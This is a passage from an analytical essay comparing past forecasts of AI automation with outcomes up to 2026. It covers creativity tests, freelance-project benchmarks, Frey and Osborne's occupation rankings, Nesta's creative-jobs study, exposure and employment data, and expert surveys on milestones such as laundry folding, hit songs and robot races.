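Psychologists use tests of divergent thinking to measure the ability to come up with unusual ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, a person lists ten words that are as unrelated as possible, and a program scores the average distance between their meanings. "Cat" and "parliament" score higher than "cat" and "dog". Chen and Ding found in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4 outscored 96% of people.

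Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared AI models with 100,000 people, the largest human sample, in *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-4 beat the human average, but the more creative half of the people, taken together, beat every model, and the top tenth did so by a wider margin. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people. The two teams used different comparison groups, and the 96% applies only when GPT-4 always picks its most probable next word. These differences probably explain much of the gap. Neither side wins consistently on other tests either. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) lists mixed results from comparisons of 100 to 256 people with a few chatbots, on tasks such as thinking of new uses for everyday objects.

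The word test itself is also limited because, as *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out, it mainly measures novelty. The paper compares AI models with two programs that have no creative ability. One draws random words from a dictionary, and the other picks words to exploit the scoring rule. A test that such a program can do well on doesn't measure the second half of the definition, that the result should be worth something.

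Research ideas are a harder test, because someone can try them out. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), early studies found that AI research ideas seemed very novel but often less practical than human ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, all about language models. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's chosen topics. Each researcher spent about 100 hours and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

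Before anyone had tried the ideas, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. After the ideas had been tried, the AI ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The AI scores fell significantly further, but the final difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

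Even the novelty score of the AI ideas fell, from 5.8 to 4.7, while that of the human ideas stayed at 4.9. Carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new, so the reviewers of the finished papers presumably saw resemblances to earlier work that weren't visible in a one-page proposal.

Si and colleagues used a Claude model from 2024. AI has since settled famous open problems in mathematics, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that it has also settled two in the physics of black holes. These ideas plainly held up when carried out. But people chose to report these successes, whereas Si and colleagues measured the average quality of AI ideas.

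### Whole commissions

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects rather than single pictures. Each of the 240 projects came with its original brief, its files and the work a professional had delivered. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours. The agents received the brief and the files but could not ask questions. Human evaluators then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

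In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's comparison put Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each.

The index leans towards creative work but also covers other kinds. Its largest categories include video and animation, graphic design, game development and audio, along with 3D modelling and architecture, which mix design with engineering. Music composition makes up roughly 6%. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs physical labour, such as local photography. They also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, and this exclusion will have lowered the scores.

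The few projects that AI completed in 2025 were mostly creative work, such as sound effects for an old-fashioned video game, logos and advertisements. Its failures had more to do with workmanship than imagination. Agents handed in eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, and drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. About 18% of the deliverables contained corrupted files. Within computer-based work, creative projects were among the first that AI could do to a client's standard, which is the opposite of what the specialness version predicts.

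### Recombination and moving goalposts

Critics reply that none of this is creativity. They argue that a model trained on millions of books or pictures blends other people's work without intending or originating anything.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found some support for this in current models. It tests them on tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models averaged 65% in October 2026 (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Epoch is one small employer with unusual work, but its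 tests directly measure how well the best public models do a job where originality matters.

Boden counted combining ideas as a kind of creativity, so calling AI output "recombination" doesn't settle whether it is creative. The objection has to be that AI can't do the transformational kind, and the experiments didn't test that. Chakrabarty and colleagues' models worked within styles that famous authors had invented, the image generators followed briefs, and the music generators worked from common genre labels. None of these systems had a chance to change the rules of an art, but neither did the freelancers and MFA writers they competed with, so the same objection would apply to them.

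The charge that AI is unoriginal can be tested. If AI only blends what it has absorbed, its work should be most conventional when it has to choose for itself. Rondini and colleagues' result fits this prediction, as do the novelty scores that fell on closer reading. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, provides a small counterexample. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers and left the subject open. In Mollick (2026), *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judged the resulting video, which has a twist ending, to be at about the level of a human expert. This is one person's impression of one video, but Rondini and colleagues tested an earlier generation of AI, so their results may no longer hold.

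Intention is harder to test because judges in a blind comparison can't see it. The experiment with calm music hints that people care about it. Of the listeners who misidentified the calm tracks, 79.1% preferred the AI one, against 14.3% of those who identified them correctly. Perhaps listeners like music more when they think a person meant it, or perhaps more discerning listeners both recognize the AI track and find it worse. Either way, wanting a song to be made by a person is a reason to buy human music, but it doesn't affect whether a machine can produce the song, which is what the old forecasts were about.

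Defenders of machine creativity complain that the definition of creativity shifts each time a machine meets it. We can check this complaint against standards that people wrote down beforehand. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that a program composing like Chopin or Bach would have to make its own way through the world and feel life as it went. In the 1990s the composer David Cope's program, which had no such experience, produced imitation Chopin that fooled trained musicians. Hofstadter did not redefine creativity in response, and he admitted that the result disturbed him.

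Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proposed a formal test of machine creativity in 2014. A human judge asks for a story, poem or picture that meets conditions the judge chooses, then adds harder conditions until the machine fails. Riedl wrote that no story generator of the time could pass. A current chatbot will handle many rounds, yet people still argue much as before about whether machines are creative, so the complaint about moving goalposts seems fair here.

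Critics who ask AI for originality or transformation are applying standards much older than the systems they are judging. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Margaret Boden described transformational creativity in 1990. Whether AI meets these standards is still an open question. It has met the more modest standard of producing good work to order, which covers most creative jobs, in pictures, songs and short prose.

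### Driving and creative work under the same thresholds

The table splits two of the four thresholds so that driving and creative work have to meet comparable standards. It separates first demonstrations done entirely on the maker's terms, such as driving on a motorway with a person ready to take over or AARON drawing by Cohen's rules, from those that involve responding to other people, such as other drivers or someone making a request. It also separates limited unaided operation, such as driving in suburban Phoenix or producing a single picture, from unaided operation that extends to the work as people normally do it. An asterisk marks each cell where the creative field came before driving.

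| Threshold | Driving | Pictures | Music | Fiction | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration, on the maker's terms | 1995 | 1970s* | 1957* | 1976* | 1956* |
| First demonstration, responding to others | 2007 | 2015 | 2020 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Parity with people on a test | 2023 | About 2024, to a brief | 2025 | 2025, short passages | Not shown for tested research ideas |
| Unaided operation, within limits | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2022 | 2026, in mathematics |
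| Unaided operation, in ordinary conditions | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Wide use | Not yet, outside a few cities | 2023* | 2026* | 2023* | No good count |

In 1956, a program called the Logic Theorist found a shorter proof of one logical theorem than the one Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had published. In 2024, Si and colleagues first had experts compare research proposals from AI with those from humans.

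Creative work came first in seven cells, all of them in the top and bottom rows. The top row is weak evidence, because a string quartet composed by rules in 1957 was little help in predicting when machines would write songs that people wanted to hear. In the second and fourth rows driving came first in every field, as the specialness version predicts. But the gap in the fourth row is only two years for pictures and fiction, which is little support for the expectation that creativity would arrive "maybe never".

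In the parity row, creative work and driving are nearly tied. GPT-4's high score on the word test came two months before Waymo's researchers published their first clear safety result. The row's dates depend on when researchers happened to run a comparison, so parity in music or fiction may well have come earlier than the studies that found it.

The fourth row also depends on how much human help a machine is allowed. Remote staff could assist Waymo's cars in Phoenix, while Midjourney's software made pictures without help from the company's staff. If remote help disqualifies the taxis, pictures came first in this row too.

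The surprise Altman described did happen in wide use, even for music, where the listening figures are weakest. Excluding fraudulent streams, AI music's share of listening on Deezer is at least three times Waymo's share of driving in California, one of the places where driverless cars are most common.

If the standard is working without any human help, driving may still arrive before creative work, as people once expected. Waymo's cars request remote help about four times per 100 rides and then usually finish the trip, while the best AI agent fails to satisfy the client on about 59 of every 100 freelance projects. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a project that takes a professional 11 hours offers many more chances for error than a 20-minute ride, and a bad logo doesn't endanger anyone. But AI's success rate on those projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, and the cars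 have needed remote help since 2020.

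## Forecasts of which occupations would be automated first

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected machines to match human thinking well before they matched human bodies. In an essay on whether machines would one day manage companies, he thought it would be surprising if they took more than another decade to duplicate the brain's problem-solving. But "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs", he wrote (quoted in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). In his view, one advantage people still had over machines was that they could walk over rough ground to wherever a problem needed solving.

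According to Simon, engineers can make a machine work in an unpredictable place either by making the machine more adaptable or by simplifying the place. Langlois illustrates this with the crossing of North America. Early explorers walked and climbed, while railway companies later laid track so that trains, which can do neither, could cross quickly. Unpredictable surroundings therefore protect a job from automation only until someone finds it worthwhile to simplify them.

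Simon was badly wrong about when problem-solving would be automated, but he expected thinking to be automated first and physical work last, which anticipated Moravec's paradox by 28 years. This order is nearly the reverse of what Altman called the conventional wisdom of the 2010s, so people who studied automation did not always hold that view.

In the early 2000s, economists still thought driving was beyond computers. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote in 2004 that a driver turning left in front of approaching cars has so much to take into account that they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the manoeuvre. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quotes this passage and a similar one from 2003, in which Levy, Murnane and David Autor called city driving and reading a scrawled cheque "minor undertakings for most adults". The three economists still classed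 both as hard to automate because nobody could write out the steps. They judged a task by whether a programmer could specify it, not by how hard people found it.

Google announced its self-driving cars in October 2010. By 2013, Frey and Osborne were writing that truck driving would soon be automated and that persuading people would not. Driving, once the standard example of a task safe from automation, was now expected to be among the first to be automated, largely because of test cars that still had a trained driver on board.

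Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down the rules of a left turn, but they wrongly assumed that a machine needs written rules. Engineers instead gave self-driving cars detailed maps and large amounts of recorded driving to learn from. Frey and Osborne understood this about driving, but they relied on much the same assumption when they argued that creative work was safe from automation.

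### How Frey and Osborne ranked 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne wanted a probability of automation for every occupation, but they felt sure about only a few. They judged 70 jobs by hand and trained a program to extend those judgments to the rest.

Frey and Osborne began with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each job involves. They matched its 2010 edition to official employment figures, which gave them 702 occupations covering about 138 million jobs. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they then judged whether existing technology, given enough data, could do all the tasks in each of 70 of these occupations. They answered yes for 37, including taxi drivers, city bus drivers, delivery drivers, cashiers and accountants, and no for 33, including fashion designers, physicists and plumbers.

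Next they chose nine O\*NET ratings as the program's data on each job. The ratings represented three bottlenecks that they believed held automation back.

| Bottleneck | O\*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped spaces and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

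Most of these ratings record how much of an ability the job demands from a person. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges quickly into crates a medium level and open-heart surgery a high level. The scale orders tasks by how hard people find them, and that order may not hold for a robot. The data therefore contained the difficulty version of the human benchmark assumption before any forecasting began.

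The program was a Gaussian process classifier, which works by resemblance. It gives each occupation a hidden score, f, and turns the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2.1 gives 0.89, and a score of −3.2 gives 0.04. A job gets a high score if its nine ratings are close to those of jobs labelled automatable, and a probability closer to 0.5 if it is unlike any of the labelled jobs. Unlike a simple weighted sum, the method also lets ratings interact, so that one may matter only when another is high.

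Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled jobs and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen "yes" job above a randomly chosen "no" job was 0.894 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.827 for the weighted sum. The result shows that Frey and Osborne's judgments followed the nine ratings consistently, but not that the judgments were right, because the test compared them only with one another.

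About 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7. That figure became famous as a forecast of job losses, although Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. They did forecast an order, describing the probability scale as "a rough timeline". A first wave would take most jobs in transport, office support and production. After a slowdown, a second wave would reach creative and social work once engineers had overcome the bottlenecks to automating it.

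| Occupation | Probability in 2013 | Label given by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.98 | None |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.89 | Automatable |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | Automatable |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | None |
| City and intercity bus drivers | 0.67 | Automatable |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | None |
| Ambulance drivers and attendants | 0.25 | None |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 | None |
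| Fine artists | 0.042 | None |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | None |
| Fashion designers | 0.021 | Not automatable |
| Music directors and composers | 0.015 | None |

Frey and Osborne's score for taxi drivers partly reflects the label they had given the job themselves. The classifier's score could contradict a label when a job's ratings pointed the other way. Waiters scored 0.94 though the researchers had labelled them not automatable, and surveyors scored only 0.38 though they had been labelled automatable. But taxi drivers, bus drivers, delivery drivers and forklift operators were all labelled automatable, so the classifier was unlikely to rate driving as hard to automate.

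Of the nine ratings, those under "perception and manipulation" cover manual skill and work in cramped spaces, but not seeing a cyclist or guessing what another driver will do. By these measures, a taxi driver's job is undemanding. Ambulance drivers received a much lower automation score than taxi drivers, presumably because they also look after patients, though they drive in the same traffic. The ranking of driving jobs therefore depends more on their other duties than on how hard it is to build a machine that drives.

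### Where the assumption about creativity comes in

Frey and Osborne defined creativity in the usual way, as newness plus value. They thought a program could easily produce something new, and knew of earlier successes such as AARON. They saw the main obstacle as stating human creative values clearly enough to put them into code. Those values also differ between cultures and change over time. Unless someone found a way round this problem, they thought, machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations "in the next decades".

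Frey and Osborne gave an engineering reason for expecting creative work to be automated late and accepted that creative machines were possible in principle, whereas Altman's idea was that creativity was "magic and human". Both led to the same predicted order of automation. Frey and Osborne's reason resembled the argument about the left turn. Image generators later learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures, without anyone first writing down what makes a picture good.

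The belief determined which bottlenecks Frey and Osborne recognised, presumably influenced their "no" for fashion designers and landscape architects, and led them to include originality and fine arts among the nine ratings. The classifier used only the researchers' opinions of 70 jobs and O\*NET's descriptions of the people who did them, so it had no information about what machines could do.

Frey and Osborne also named dexterity as a bottleneck, but in their results it protected jobs far less. The table gives average ratings out of 100.

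| Rating | Jobs at low risk | Jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 32 |
| Fine arts | 12 | 1.3 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 32 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 40 |

The classifier rated jobs that needed skilled hands as more automatable on average. This helps explain how roofers got a score of 0.90 and manicurists 0.95, even though the study described handling irregular objects as an unsolved problem. It doesn't prove that the classifier counted dexterity in favour of automation, because many manual jobs also require little originality or persuasion.

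Frey and Osborne ranked taxi drivers as more automatable than artists, composers and writers, and whether that ranking has held up depends on the threshold for automation. It matches the order in which machines first did the work unaided within limits, provided that remote help doesn't disqualify the taxis. But machine-made pictures, fiction and music came into wide use before automated driving. Frey and Osborne's own standard was stricter than either of these, since they asked whether machines could do every task in a job, and no machine can yet do everything that a taxi driver or a novelist does.

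They later pointed to fashion models as a success, because companies began generating digital models a few years after the forecast. The prediction was good, but the reasoning behind it doesn't hold up well. The technology can replace a model in an advertisement by generating the whole picture, so it also does the photographer's job, yet the same ranking gave photographers a 0.021 probability of automation.

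### Nesta's study of creative jobs

The British innovation charity Nesta applied the 2013 scores to creative work. In *Creativity vs. Robots*, Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne (2015) trained a second classifier to estimate how likely each occupation was to be creative. They used 59 US occupations that corresponded to the British government's list of creative jobs and 61 that they had chosen as clearly uncreative. They estimated that 21% of American workers and 24% of British workers had highly creative jobs.

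Bakhshi and colleagues then compared these results with the probabilities of automation. In the highly creative group, 86% of American workers and 87% of British workers were at low or no risk, and nobody was at high risk. They wrote that this strongly confirmed the intuition that creative jobs were more "future-proof".

Comparing the creativity scores with the automation scores confirmed very little, because the two sets weren't independent. The automation scores came from the 2013 study, which had already counted originality and fine arts as obstacles to automation. The creativity scores also drew on O\*NET's ratings for originality and fine arts. A job that rated highly on both would therefore tend to look both creative and safe from automation, regardless of what machines could do. An independent check would have needed evidence about machines, such as blind comparisons of pictures or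 stories.

A footnote in Nesta's blog post *Creativity versus robots* gives an average automation probability of 0.29 for the 30 occupations on the government's list. This is much higher than the 0.038 for writers, partly because the list also includes smiths and forge workers. Bakhshi and colleagues matched them to American operators of forging machines, who had a probability of 0.93 in the 2013 ranking. The average is therefore a poor guide to the probability for artists or authors.

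Bakhshi and colleagues also expected computers to make creative workers more productive, citing musicians who test ideas on computers. That could still be true now that machines write songs, since a tool can help composers even if it also produces music for people who would otherwise have hired them.

### What Frey and Osborne changed their minds about

Ten years after their original ranking, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated automation. They withdrew part of their 2013 claim about social intelligence, which they had supported by citing chatbots' failure to pass for human in text conversations. By 2023, chatbots were good enough that this evidence no longer held. Their new rule of thumb was that if people can do a task remotely, AI can potentially do it too. They still expected people to keep work that depends on meeting in person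 and building trust.

The reappraisal contains no new scores, but some of its predictions are very different from those made in 2013. Frey and Osborne now expected travel agents to vanish, along with telemarketers and call-centre operators. They had originally given telemarketers a score of 0.99 and travel agents only 0.099, in the same range as police officers and chefs.

They also gave up part of their claim about creativity. They wrote that AI could now recombine existing ideas and was better suited to sequels than to new narratives. In their view, it might write another Batman plot, though probably a dull one without human help, but it would not write Ingmar Bergman's film *The Seventh Seal*. In 2013 they had counted recombination as one of the processes behind creativity and said the challenge was to find combinations that "make sense". Since most paid creative work relies on recombination,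 this concession removes much of the reason for the low scores of creative occupations.

Frey and Osborne kept their claim about original breakthroughs, using the example of *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp presented as art in 1917. AI does best when its developers can specify its aim, such as the score in a video game, but nobody could have specified the aim of *Fountain* beforehand. They also cited a crowdsourcing experiment in which AI's solutions had high potential financial value but were generally less novel than people's.

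The mathematics of 2026 tests this argument only in part. Frey and Osborne justified low scores for scientific occupations by the creativity the work requires, so the fact that AI has settled famous open problems counts against their 2013 score of 0.047 for mathematicians. But the aim in mathematics is unusually clear, because a proof is either valid or not. Success at proofs therefore doesn't show whether AI could come up with something like *Fountain*.

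They were less accurate about future progress. They suggested that language models might already be close to their upper limit, and that making them larger would not greatly extend what machines could automate. AI agents have since made progress on freelance projects, which shows that the limit was not close. But developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models, so this progress doesn't prove that size alone was enough.

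Frey and Osborne explained why driverless cars lagged behind chatbots. A fatal crash, unlike a bad paragraph, can't be undone, and traffic produces too many rare events for the training data to cover them all. Their example was a snowman in the middle of the road. They expected automation of physical tasks to continue mainly in places that engineers could simplify, such as warehouses. Simplifying the environment was Simon's second method from 1960.

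They added that jobs involving complex perception and manipulation remained relatively safe, "as we deemed that they were in 2013". The text of the 2013 paper supports this, but its scores for drivers don't, and the reappraisal doesn't mention those scores. The 2013 paper also suggested that cars could cope with snow by comparing the road with records from the last snowfall, but driverless taxis have only just begun to carry paying passengers in snowy cities.

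In 2023, the consultancy McKinsey also brought forward its estimate of the earliest year in which technology might match the median person at understanding natural language, from 2027 to 2023.

### Exposure, use and employment

Frey and Osborne's reappraisal also criticises estimates that count the share of a job's tasks machines can do. Their counterexample is the lamplighter, who carried a ladder and torch from one gas lamp to the next. Cities installed electric lights, and eventually workers at a substation could switch on whole streets. A list of the lamplighter's tasks would have made the job look safe, because no robot could climb a lamppost.

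Counting tasks nevertheless became the usual way to study language models. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks in the O\*NET database. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that 19% had at least half.

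The occupations at the two ends of their scale show how this measure differs from the 2013 ranking.

| Occupation | Exposure to language models, broadest measure (human ratings) | Probability of automation in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | All tasks | 0.99 |
| Mathematicians | All tasks | 0.047 |
| Writers and authors | All tasks | 0.038 |
| Short-order cooks | No tasks | 0.94 |
| Cement masons | No tasks | 0.94 |
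| Dishwashers | No tasks | 0.77 |

Pairing each of the first three occupations with each of the last three gives nine comparisons. The 2013 ranking and the exposure measure put the pair in the same order in three comparisons, all involving tax preparers, and in the opposite order in the other six. These extreme cases can't give a correlation for all occupations, but they suggest that the two rankings agree on paperwork and differ on creative and manual work.

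Eloundou and colleagues measured which tasks language models could speed up, so physical jobs such as driving and dishwashing were bound to score low, however good robots might be. Their results therefore don't prove that the old order was backwards. Their method made physical jobs look safe, just as Nesta's had made creative jobs look safe. Exposure also includes tasks that a person still does, only faster. A novelist who drafts in half the time with a chatbot counts as fully exposed, even if the chatbot can't write a decent novel alone.

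Data on actual use have a similar limitation, because people take to a chatbot only the work it might help with. In February 2025 Anthropic matched conversations with its chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks. About 37% concerned computing and mathematical work and about 10% concerned arts and media, while farming, fishing and forestry made up 0.1%. The 2013 ranking had put the probability of automation for developers of software applications at 0.042, so one of its supposedly safest occupations became one of the heaviest users of AI. The usage figures show where chatbots are popular, but they do not measure automation by other machines, such as self-driving tractors.

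Employment figures measure ability even less directly. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from a large American payroll company to study workers aged 22 to 25. They reported that employment of these workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Young software developers were among those affected. That October, researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. The two findings are compatible, because a change among young workers in a few occupations can be too small to show in the total. Interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may also explain some of the fall in young workers' employment.

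Job advertisements show what employers want from the people they still hire. Wang, Baksy and colleagues (2025), in *Demand for Creativity and AI Skills in the Post-ChatGPT Labour Market*, analysed 168 million British advertisements from 2016 to 2024, using a language-processing program to identify demand for creativity and AI skills. When they grouped the advertisements by occupation, area and month, groups with more demand for AI skills also tended to have more demand for creativity, and the link became stronger after ChatGPT's release.

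The effect is small. Wang and colleagues report that, for highly skilled jobs in areas with many creative businesses, a 10-point rise in the share of advertisements asking for AI skills was associated with a 0.42-point rise in the share asking for creativity. They reached that figure by adding coefficients from different versions of their statistical model. The final version alone gives a rise of about 0.19 points, up from 0.06 before ChatGPT. The study also has no comparison group unaffected by ChatGPT, and advertisements show what employers hope for, which may differ from what new employees do.

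Even a large effect would have more than one possible explanation. Employers might ask for creativity because AI lacks it, or because AI now produces dozens of usable designs and someone has to choose between them. Only the first explanation supports the old view of creative work, but both would produce the same job advertisements.

Jobs can also change when the machine's part in the work is small. Frey and Osborne cite research, co-written by Frey, which found that taxi drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% when Uber entered an American city. Satellite navigation had made knowledge of the streets less valuable, so more people could compete for the work, but a person still drove every car. Conversely, a machine can surpass people at a job without reducing the number of people who do it. Simon explained why in 1960. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic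 but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, companies will use them mainly for arithmetic, so the share of bookkeepers among their employees will fall and the share of stenographers will rise. Employment alone would therefore be a misleading measure of whether computers can take dictation.

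## Expert surveys that gave dates for single tasks, scored to the end of 2026

Forecasts for single tasks are easier to score than forecasts for occupations such as "writer" or "taxi driver", because an occupation combines tasks that machines may learn decades apart. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known set of single-task forecasts, which comes from a 2016 survey. The survey went to every researcher who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied, about one in five.

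The survey asked when each of 32 milestones would become feasible. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, even if none would choose to. Each researcher saw only a few milestones, so each milestone received between 24 and 52 answers.

The table gives twelve of the milestones, three each from games, physical work, writing and music, and code and mathematics. The last column is the number of years after 2016 at which the researchers' combined forecast reached 50%.

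| Task | What the survey asked for | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 |
| Laundry | Fold as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 5.6 |
| StarCraft 2 | Beat the best players at least half the time, from video of the screen | 6.0 |
| Simple Python code | Write readable code for algorithms such as sorting a list | 8.2 |
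| LEGO | Assemble any set from its instructions, with non-specialised robot hardware | 8.4 |
| Atari | Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games | 8.8 |
| School essay | Write a history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 9.6 |
| Hit song | Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40, as finished audio | 11.4 |
| 5 km race | Beat the fastest human runners through city streets with a two-legged robot | 11.8 |
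| Bestseller | Write fiction good enough for the New York Times bestseller list | 33.0 |
| Putnam competition | Match the best entrants in a university mathematics contest | 33.8 |
| Publishable mathematics | Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of the theorems too | 43.4 |

Much of this order looks like the difficulty version of the human benchmark assumption. Folding shirts, which almost anyone can do, comes early, and research mathematics comes last. The specialness version fits less well, because the dates for the two creative tasks are more than 20 years apart. The researchers expected robots to fold laundry and build LEGO before machines wrote hit songs, but they did not place all creative work last. In a separate question about occupations, they put truck driving at about 2027, close to the hit song.

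The respondents expected their own occupation to be automated last. Depending on where they had studied, their combined forecasts put automation 10 to 13 years away for truck drivers, 10 to 20 for shop assistants, 31 to 46 for surgeons and 80 to 124 for AI researchers. When a 2023 survey asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, which includes work like the researchers' own, with 91 answers. Arts and media came fifth with 39.

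### The first scoring, in 2023

Levermore (2023), writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, used the Brier score to grade all 32 forecasts. This score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%.

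The researchers had given the years by which each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. For each task, Levermore used the highest probability whose year had passed by five and a half years after the survey, which left a laboratory one more year to build the system. Poker had reached 90% and machines had mastered it, so its squared error was (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Laundry had reached 50% and no robot could do it, so its error was 0.25. Writing Python code had reached only 10%, although machines could already do it, so its error was 0.81.

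Over all 32 milestones the score was 0.21. Levermore judged that machines had met ten of them, close to the nine or so that he estimated the researchers' forecasts implied. Making every forecast 1.5 times later (0.27) or 1.5 times sooner (0.29) gave a worse score.

To test whether the researchers had the order right, Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones. He did this only once, and the score rose to 0.31. The scores for all the other shuffles can be worked out from his table, where, after rounding, one milestone has a probability of 90%, seven have 50% and 24 have 10%. With ten of the 32 met, the average over every possible shuffle is 0.27, so his was worse than average. About one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts, which makes the test weak evidence that the researchers had the order right.

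The rounding also discards most of the order of the forecasts. The researchers expected a machine to read aloud like a voice actor in 10 years and to win the Putnam in 35. Levermore's score counts both as 10%, while a rank correlation keeps their order.

Levermore calls his verdicts a little subjective, and his 90% range for the number of milestones met runs from 7 to 15. He marked the school essay as unmet three months after ChatGPT appeared. He also marked Atari as unmet, though Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, count it as achieved in March 2020. Overall, he found that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

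The wording of the survey's questions is another source of noise. Researchers asked to name a year gave the hit song a 50% chance within 10 years, while those asked for the probability within 10 years gave it 27.5%. The wording can also affect the order of the tasks, because it doesn't shift every forecast equally. When Levermore checked ten milestones, asking for a probability gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

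### Robots that fold, build and run

The surveyed researchers expected that by about 2022 a robot would fold a mixed pile of clothes as fast as a shop employee. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, took about 25 minutes to fold a towel, and by 2022 a two-armed system could fold 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour. In 2025 a robot from the start-up Dyna Robotics folded napkins for 24 hours, with 99.4% success at about 60% of human speed. That November a robot from another start-up, Physical Intelligence, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to it. None of these robots matched a shop employee's speed on a mixed pile.

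Household robots, like driverless taxis, have relied on remote help. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, a person in a headset controlled it for every chore.

Robots were further from assembling LEGO sets. The largest sets have thousands of pieces, and the instructions are pictures that the robot has to interpret. In 2025 the company Generalist AI showed a robot copying small structures that a person had built from a few bricks, which is much simpler than building a set sold in shops.

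In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and six finished. The winner took 2 hours 40 minutes, stopping for battery changes while human helpers jogged alongside. A year later, a robot made by the phone company Honor steered itself and won the same event in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes.

The survey's milestone was a 5 km race against the fastest people, and nobody has staged exactly that. The robots in Beijing ran in a separate lane from the human runners. But Honor's robot averaged a pace over 21 km that would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than the human road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds. A laboratory whose robot can average that pace for 21 km could surely do the same for 5 km, so the milestone was feasible by April 2026, about two years ahead of the forecast.

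This reverses the order the researchers expected for physical work, which put laundry six years before the race. The task that is harder for people came first within physical work too, since nearly everyone can fold a shirt and nobody alive can outrun that robot.

### From the Putnam to the Riemann hypothesis

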